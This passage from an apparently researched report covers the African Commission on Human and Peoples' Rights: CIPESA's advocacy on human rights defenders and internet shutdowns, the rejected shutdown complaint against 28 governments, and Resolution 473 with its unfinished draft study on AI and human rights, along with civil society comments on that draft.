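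CIPESA and the Alliance also asked the Commission to delete or define "African traditional values", a phrase they said governments could use to label defenders as foreign agents. They wanted the Commission to drop several duties on defenders, including vague ones about "external interference" and destabilising institutions. CIPESA gives a similar warning in its case against Rwanda's speech laws, that officials can use vague wording against their critics.

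On digital rights, they proposed that states should:

- not order shutdowns or monitor defenders' online organising;
- protect defenders' use of encrypted platforms;
- not use cybercrime laws to prosecute legitimate human rights work, including whistleblowing and digital journalism.

They proposed new wording for many of the clauses, so anyone can compare it line by line with the Commission's next draft. A match would not necessarily show their influence, because the Commission had also invited comments from others.

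### The complaint against 28 governments

CIPESA has also tried to get the Commission to rule that shutdowns violate the Charter. It was one of 16 organisations that filed Communication 742/20, a complaint that the Commission's secretariat received on 27 February 2020. ACHPR's *African Freedom of Expression Exchange v. Algeria and 27 Others* (2020) sets out their allegation that 28 governments had each deliberately disrupted the internet or other telecommunications at least once, violating the rights to expression, association and assembly. Cameroon, for example, had cut off two regions for 94 days in 2017, and Benin had shut down the internet hours before the polls opened in April 2019. The complainants wanted the Commission to declare the shutdowns unlawful and ask African heads of state to prohibit the practice.

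The Commission refused to open the case. It first removed Morocco and Somaliland, which were not parties to the Charter. It found no prima facie violation by the other 26, meaning the complainants had not submitted enough facts to suggest that a violation was likely. It called their allegations "largely vague" and noted that the complainants often blamed "the government" without saying which authority was responsible or what effect the disruption had.

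The Commission stopped before the admissibility stage, although some commentators describe the complaint as inadmissible. It therefore never decided whether the complainants should have gone to national courts first, or whether the shutdowns violated Article 9. The complainants argued that they could not go to national courts because none could hear a case against all 28 governments. This argument was weak because they could have brought separate cases, and their own complaint mentioned court orders that had restored internet access in Zimbabwe and Sudan.

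The Commission's criticism was fair for some countries. On Malawi, for example, the complainants reported that connectivity fell after voting in May 2019 but did not allege that anyone had ordered this. Their allegations about Togo were stronger. They dated the shutdowns to September 2017, and in 2020 the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) found that Togo's shutdowns that month had violated freedom of expression. Togo could not show that any law authorised them. That case concerned one government and one series of events, whereas the complaint to the Commission gave most countries only a few lines.

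Prince-Agbodjan, Dongar and Afogo, in *Les limitations de l'accès à internet en Afrique*, agree that the complaint lacked evidence but argue that the Commission should have asked for more before deciding. Its rules required the secretary to request missing information from complainants. They also cite a case against Cameroon in which the Commission gave the complainants two months to submit evidence and arguments. This example is less convincing than the rule because that case had already reached the admissibility stage. Still, requesting more information would have taken the Commission little effort and might have let the better-documented allegations proceed.

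The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has also asked for firm evidence. It unanimously refused to order urgent measures in a case about shutdowns in Benin because the applicants had not proved urgency or irreparable harm. Documenting shutdowns, as speakers at CIPESA's side event recommended, could therefore matter as much as legal argument.

### Do the standards change what governments do?

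In CIPESA's own assessment, Wanyama (2025) concluded that neither Resolution 362 nor Resolution 580 appeared to have had an impact. He cited figures from the KeepItOn coalition, a campaign against internet shutdowns, which counted 17 disruptions in Africa in 2023 and 21 in 2024. The increase gives no sign that Resolution 580 worked, but it does not prove that the resolution had no effect. Many African countries held elections in 2024, and there might have been even more disruptions without the resolution.

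Ilori thinks the Commission could do more to put its standards into practice. He rejects the idea that soft law is inherently weak and proposes an implementation plan for the 2019 Declaration, starting in a few pilot countries. Under the plan, governments would repeal or amend conflicting laws, judges would receive training, and each national human rights institution would have a desk to track progress. He cites as a precedent the Commission's 2013 Model Law on Access to Information, which it promoted in six pilot countries. By 2022, more than half of African countries had a dedicated access to information law. Ilori credits the Model Law with part of the increase.

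This precedent may not carry over to shutdowns. A government can pass an information law and then apply it slowly, as ARTICLE 19 found in Rwanda, but to end election shutdowns it must give up a means of control when it most wants one. Training and model laws would probably help most where officials are willing to comply but don't know how.

Governments do not always answer the Special Rapporteur's appeals. On 14 January 2026, the day before Uganda's general election, the Special Rapporteur joined an urgent appeal asking the government to restore the internet. A public statement followed two days later. Topsy-Sonoo's report lists 13 urgent appeals on expression and related rights between December 2025 and May 2026, but only three replies, two from Algeria and one from Egypt. It records no reply from Uganda or Gabon about their internet restrictions. Uganda did release Sarah Bireete, whose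 detention was the subject of another appeal, but the report does not establish that the appeal led to her release.

People who challenge governments can still use soft law. Principle 43 of the Declaration requires states to explain in their periodic reports to the Commission how they have complied with it. Topsy-Sonoo has asked NGOs and national human rights institutions to submit shadow reports on expression and access to information whenever a state reports. An organisation could use a shadow report to ask, for example, which judge approved a surveillance operation or which law authorised a shutdown.

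In court, a binding treaty and good evidence matter more than the Declaration. The ECOWAS ruling against Togo depended on treaty rights and the absence of a national law. Wanyama wants campaigners to bring more such cases in national and regional courts, and wants the African Union's election observers to look at internet freedom.

At the session where it adopted Resolution 580, the Commission also decided to study how far states had implemented its non-binding instruments on access to information, according to ACHPR (2024).

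## What did Resolution 473 ask for, and what became of the African Commission's AI study?

The African Commission's 2019 Declaration dealt with AI mainly as something internet companies use. The Commission addressed AI more broadly in Resolution 473, which it adopted at an online session held from 19 to 25 February 2021. It asked governments to bring AI into line with the African Charter and committed itself to a study. The Commission released a draft in April 2025, but as of December 2026 there is no public record of a final version.

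### What the Commission decided in 2021

In its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), the ACHPR recognised that AI, robotics and other new technologies present "both opportunities and perils" for human rights. It wanted Africans to share the benefits fairly but named no particular opportunity. The dangers it listed included autonomous systems outside human control, deepfakes, online hate speech, and harm to privacy, work, education and health. It also noted that platforms' use of algorithms to take down content may remove evidence of human rights abuses. Africa had no comprehensive framework that made AI companies comply with human rights obligations.

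The Commission asked states to:

- make the development and use of AI compatible with the Charter and with principles such as privacy, fairness and accountability;
- adapt imported AI to African needs, and consider African values when writing rules for it;
- make sure that people affected by an AI decision can easily understand it;
- work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI;
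- keep AI that has far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control.

In Resolution 473, the African Commission asked the African Union and regional bodies to develop a regulatory framework for the continent. It also promised a study "in order to further develop guidelines and norms" and said it would work with an African group of experts.

Resolution 473 is therefore mostly a decision to study AI. Its requests to states are soft law and too general to settle most practical questions. For example, the resolution does not establish whether police may scan faces in a crowd, who must approve the scanning, or how accurate the software must be.

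The request on human control comes closest to a rule. In its 2015 general comment on the right to life, the Commission had already written that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control. In Resolution 473 it extended this from weapons to all AI with far-reaching consequences, which could include software that decides on welfare payments or asylum claims. But it called this an "emerging norm" that "should be codified", so it evidently did not consider the principle settled. It also did not define "meaningful", so the resolution gives no test for whether formal control is enough, as when an official approves hundreds of automated decisions a day without reading them.

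### From the resolution to a draft

Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* dates the study's inception workshop to 2023, two years after the resolution. Commissioner Solomon Ayele Dersso, the study's focal point, led it with Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. The University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights gave technical support.

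Experts reviewed a first draft in Nairobi from 2 to 4 May 2024. Dersso took a revised version to a wider consultation in Kigali on 30 September and 1 October. According to Future Media News' *African Commission on Human and People’s Rights (ACHPR) Focal Point* (2024), which carried the Commission's notice, the Kigali meeting was meant to check whether the revision reflected the experts' feedback and to hear from people outside the technology field. The Commission released the next draft on 8 April 2025 and took public comments until 8 May. One month was short for a document of well over 100 pages, and the Commission later allowed three months for comments on its data access guidelines.

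After each session, the Commission issues a communiqué that normally lists the documents it has adopted. None of the eight communiqués it issued between May 2025 and July 2026 mentions the AI study. In May 2025 the Commission extended the deadlines for three other studies, according to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 83rd Ordinary Session* (2025). A year later it adopted a study on climate change, according to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), and in July 2026 it gave more time to a study of digital violence against women (ACHPR, 2026). Resolution 473 set no deadline for the AI study, so the Commission has never had to extend one or publicly explain the delay.

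The Commission may have discussed the study at its next session, which opened in Dakar on 12 October 2026. AI came up there. The headline of Ndongo (2026), in *Droits humains*, was that Senegal wanted human rights to adapt to developments in AI. But no communiqué from the session appears to be public yet.

Even if the Commission adopted the study, it would still have to write AI guidelines and norms for Africa. It planned to use the study as a basis for them. It has moved faster on narrower subjects such as data access, where it published draft guidelines about a year and a half after calling for them.

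### The draft's argument

ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) goes through the Charter right by right and sets out how AI could help or harm each one. These are some of its main points on civil and political rights:

| Charter right | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination (Articles 2 and 3) | Wider access to finance; tools that meet the needs of women, older people and people with disabilities | Bias from unrepresentative data; exclusion of people who lack infrastructure, money or AI literacy |
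| Life (Article 4) | Better diagnosis; faster disaster response; bomb disposal | Autonomous weapons; lethal AI in the hands of armed groups |
| Liberty (Article 6) | Fewer wrongful arrests | Mass monitoring; biased predictions of crime; opaque decisions at borders |
| Fair trial (Article 7) | Quicker legal research; smaller case backlogs | Evidence that the accused cannot cross-examine; rulings that are hard to appeal because nobody can explain them |
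| Expression (Article 9) | Translation between African languages; speech tools for people with disabilities | Automated moderation that silences dissent |

Other parts cover work, health, education and property, and the rights of groups such as children and sexual minorities.

The drafters describe most of the benefits as things that AI "can" do. They suggest, for instance, that predictive policing could reduce wrongful arrests by preventing crime, then warn that it could lead the police to target particular communities. They do not compare how often each has happened in Africa, so a government could quote only the claim that supports its position.

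The drafters are more decisive about discrimination. Many AI strategies promise to "mitigate" bias, but the drafters point out that human rights treaties require states to prohibit and eliminate discrimination. They also doubt that statistical measures of "algorithmic fairness" can satisfy this duty, because whether treatment is discriminatory depends on context. This usefully corrects policies that treat some discrimination as acceptable. States still need measurement, though, since they can hardly eliminate discrimination they haven't detected, and the drafters themselves recommend fairness audits.

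#### Peoples' rights and African conditions

The African Charter protects peoples as well as individuals. Article 19 prohibits the domination of one people by another, and Article 20 protects self-determination. The draft has a separate part on peoples' rights, with sections on development, peace and the environment.

The drafters use these articles to criticise "data colonialism", in which powerful companies, mostly from outside Africa, exploit Africans' data for their own gain. Suppose a foreign company recorded thousands of people speaking a local language, trained a voice assistant on the recordings, and sold it back to them. Under data protection law, the question would be whether each speaker had consented. On the drafters' argument, it would also matter whether the community as a whole had any say in the product or any share of the profit.

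It is less clear how a community would enforce such a claim. Governments, not companies, are parties to the Charter, so the argument mainly gives governments a reason to regulate. Governments could also misuse the argument. The drafters worry that storing data abroad undermines national sovereignty, but requiring companies to keep data in the country may make it easier for the government's own security services to obtain.

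The drafters are cautious about how much AI can do for Africa at present. They note that infrastructure varies widely between countries, that only some have a national AI strategy, and that AI cannot meet many people's basic needs. They add that the continent needs studies and practical experience to get beyond talk of potential benefits. Foreign developers often design AI for other societies, and many African languages and accents are missing from the data.

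The drafters also see a problem with how human rights law assigns responsibility. The law developed when the state had the most power over people's lives, but private companies now control much of AI. The drafters conclude that states must supervise these companies as well as their own conduct, and that foreign companies should answer for their operations in Africa. More speculatively, they ask whether the Charter's duties on individuals could extend to corporations and even to AI systems. Extending them to corporations might help, but a company could try to avoid blame by citing a duty placed on its AI system.

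#### Human control and the recommendations

The draft is stricter than Resolution 473 on lethal force. Under the Commission's interpretation of the right to life, police may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect another life. The drafters reason that machines lack the understanding of a situation needed to judge this, and conclude that the law "excludes without exception" any reliance on autonomy or algorithmic decision-making in matters of lethal force. Read literally, this would cover a system that only recommends a target, even if a person fires the weapon. This standard is much clearer than "meaningful human control", and governments that want such systems for their police or armies would probably resist it.

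The draft's main recommendation to the African Union is a new treaty, an African Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights. The drafters suggest learning from the Council of Europe's recent convention on AI. They argue that existing laws, including data protection laws, are insufficient, and recommend that each country also have its own AI governance framework. Companies would face more regulation and oversight. The drafters favour transparency requirements, audits and ways for people to obtain redress.

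### A worked example: facial recognition in policing

Suppose a police force buys a facial recognition system from abroad and uses it at a protest. The software matches a woman's face to a photograph of a wanted person, and officers arrest her.

The drafters accept that better identification could protect liberty, since the police would arrest fewer of the wrong people, but this depends on how accurate the software is for the people it is used on. The drafters warn that facial recognition used to aim weapons may fail to identify people of colour accurately, and the same fault could lead to wrongful arrests. Under their reading of the Charter, a supplier's assurance that it had reduced the error rate would not be enough if the remaining errors fell mainly on one group. Resolution 473 supports this, because it asks states to adapt imported AI to African conditions. At a minimum, the police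 would presumably have to test the system on local people before using it.

If the case went to trial, the woman would need to challenge the match. Her lawyer could ask a human witness how good the light was but could not question an algorithm, and the supplier might refuse to explain how it works. The drafters treat this as a threat to the right to cross-examine witnesses. Resolution 473 would also entitle her to an explanation she could easily understand.

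Human control is harder to apply here because the officer who decided to arrest her was formally in charge but may simply have trusted the screen. The drafters' absolute rule would apply if the police shot her because of the match, but it would not settle how carefully an officer must check a match before an arrest.

The woman's strongest argument may come from the 2019 Declaration's ban on mass surveillance, since the police scanned everyone at the protest. CIPESA and its partners also found the draft weakest on privacy.

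### What CIPESA and its partners wanted changed

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) prepared joint comments on the draft with CIPESA and three other members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa: the Baseiota Foundation, the Women of Uganda Network, and Thomas & Michael Advocates/Walezi Wa Katiba. ICNL (2025) published them in June. The comments don't show which points came from CIPESA.

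In ICNL's *Comments and Input*, the groups praised the drafters for cutting the study substantially since the Nairobi and Kigali meetings. They also welcomed the review of African treaties as a firm foundation, and the attention to women, children, older people and people with disabilities. Most of the comments, however, concern gaps:

- **Privacy.** The draft did not adequately cover surveillance or the use of personal data to train AI, and needed recommendations on both.
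- **Association.** A section on freedom of association and assembly discussed only assembly. Governments could use AI to track the activities and funding of critical organisations.
- **Access to information.** The draft neglected how governments buy AI. Procurement rules should require them to report where a system comes from and to assess its risks to human rights first.
- **Participation.** The drafters should have stressed the public's role in making AI policy. The groups offered Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act as a good example, because civil society had commented on the bill and attended workshops about it.
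- **Examples.** The section on civil and political rights lacked specific African cases. The groups mentioned attempts to use AI during elections and in policing assemblies in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda, but gave no details of their own.

The gap on privacy probably comes from the draft's structure. The drafters organised it around the rights in the Charter, which has no article on privacy, so privacy has no section of its own. The groups answered that the Commission has repeatedly found privacy to be implied by other rights. That was a good point, although they wrongly attributed the 43 principles of the 2019 Declaration to Resolution 362.

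Their most important criticism is that the draft's findings do not support its recommendations. The draft recommends a treaty modelled partly on the Council of Europe's without assessing whether that treaty would deal with Africa's problems. It calls existing laws insufficient without closely examining what they cover or whether better enforcement would be enough. Without that analysis, a government could dismiss the proposed treaty as unnecessary. The groups also pointed out that the Commission cannot adopt a treaty for the African Union. They wanted recommendations that the Commission could carry out itself, such as closer cooperation with other African Union bodies and with national human rights institutions.

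The groups wanted a shorter study, with a methodology of five pages or less, but also asked for new material on privacy, association, procurement, deepfakes of women, and rural communities. The drafters could make room by cutting general statements about AI, as the groups suggested, but they would have to cut a lot.

The groups proposed very little wording, far less than CIPESA later did for the declaration on human rights defenders. Their most specific request on AI was for the study to call on governments to stop using facial recognition and similar technologies until comprehensive safeguards are in place. In the example above, the police could not have used the system until those safeguards existed. CIPESA and APC asked Rwanda for something similar the following month. The groups did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient, so a government could declare its existing law comprehensive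 and keep using the technology.

Other organisations said less about the draft. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA)'s *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025) mostly summarised it. MISA asked for African-led policies, audits, transparency and redress, largely repeating the drafters' own proposals, and did not question their evidence. Amnesty International's *DRAFT Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence*, a short notice on its Dutch website, announced the call for comments without adding any. The joint comments would be much more useful to someone revising the text, but with no final version to compare, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the drafters accepted any of them.

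### How the Commission has used its work on AI

The Commission has spoken about AI internationally without waiting for a final study. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General invited views on military AI and its implications for peace and security. Dersso (2025) replied for the Commission in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights’ Focal Point*, with help from Thompson Chengeta, the consultant on the AI study. Dersso cited Resolution 473 as part of the basis for the Commission's views.

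Dersso's most distinctive argument comes from Article 23 of the Charter, which gives all peoples a right to national and international peace and security. Debates about military AI often concern how armies use it once a war has begun. If peace is itself a right, Dersso argues, states must also ensure that AI doesn't help to start or prolong conflicts. He then asks them to:

1. obey the ban on the use of force in international law;
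2. follow human rights and humanitarian law when they use AI in conflict;
3. be transparent about how they develop, use and transfer military AI;
4. hold institutions and individuals accountable for violations, and compensate or otherwise redress victims;
5. share the technical knowledge that countries need to regulate it.

On the last point, he cites the jamming of satellite navigation in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo and the use of armed drones by an Islamic State affiliate in West Africa. African states thus already face new military technology, though neither example necessarily involves AI.

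Dersso also addresses the mining of minerals that military AI depends on, such as cobalt and lithium. Competition over minerals fuels some African conflicts. Article 21 gives peoples the right to dispose freely of their natural resources, so he wants strict oversight of extraction and a fair share of the benefits. The link is real, but rules on military AI can't easily address it because the same minerals go into phones and electric cars.

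In the 2025 submission, he mentions human control only briefly and does not repeat the draft's exclusion of algorithms from decisions on lethal force, possibly because the Commission had made a separate submission on autonomous weapons in May 2024. A diplomat who read only the 2025 submission would not learn how strict the draft is.

According to CIPESA, the Commission also highlighted AI, misinformation and disinformation as risks to electoral integrity in its 2026 resolution on elections.

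The UN is now preparing a study that overlaps with part of the Commission's. In Resolution 62/11, adopted at its June–July 2026 session, the Human Rights Council asked the UN human rights office to study emerging threats to freedom of expression, including from AI. The office must consult national human rights institutions and other stakeholders, according to *62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) by GANHRI, the global alliance of those institutions. The study is due at the Council's 67th session, which would be in early 2028 if the Council keeps to its usual three sessions a year.
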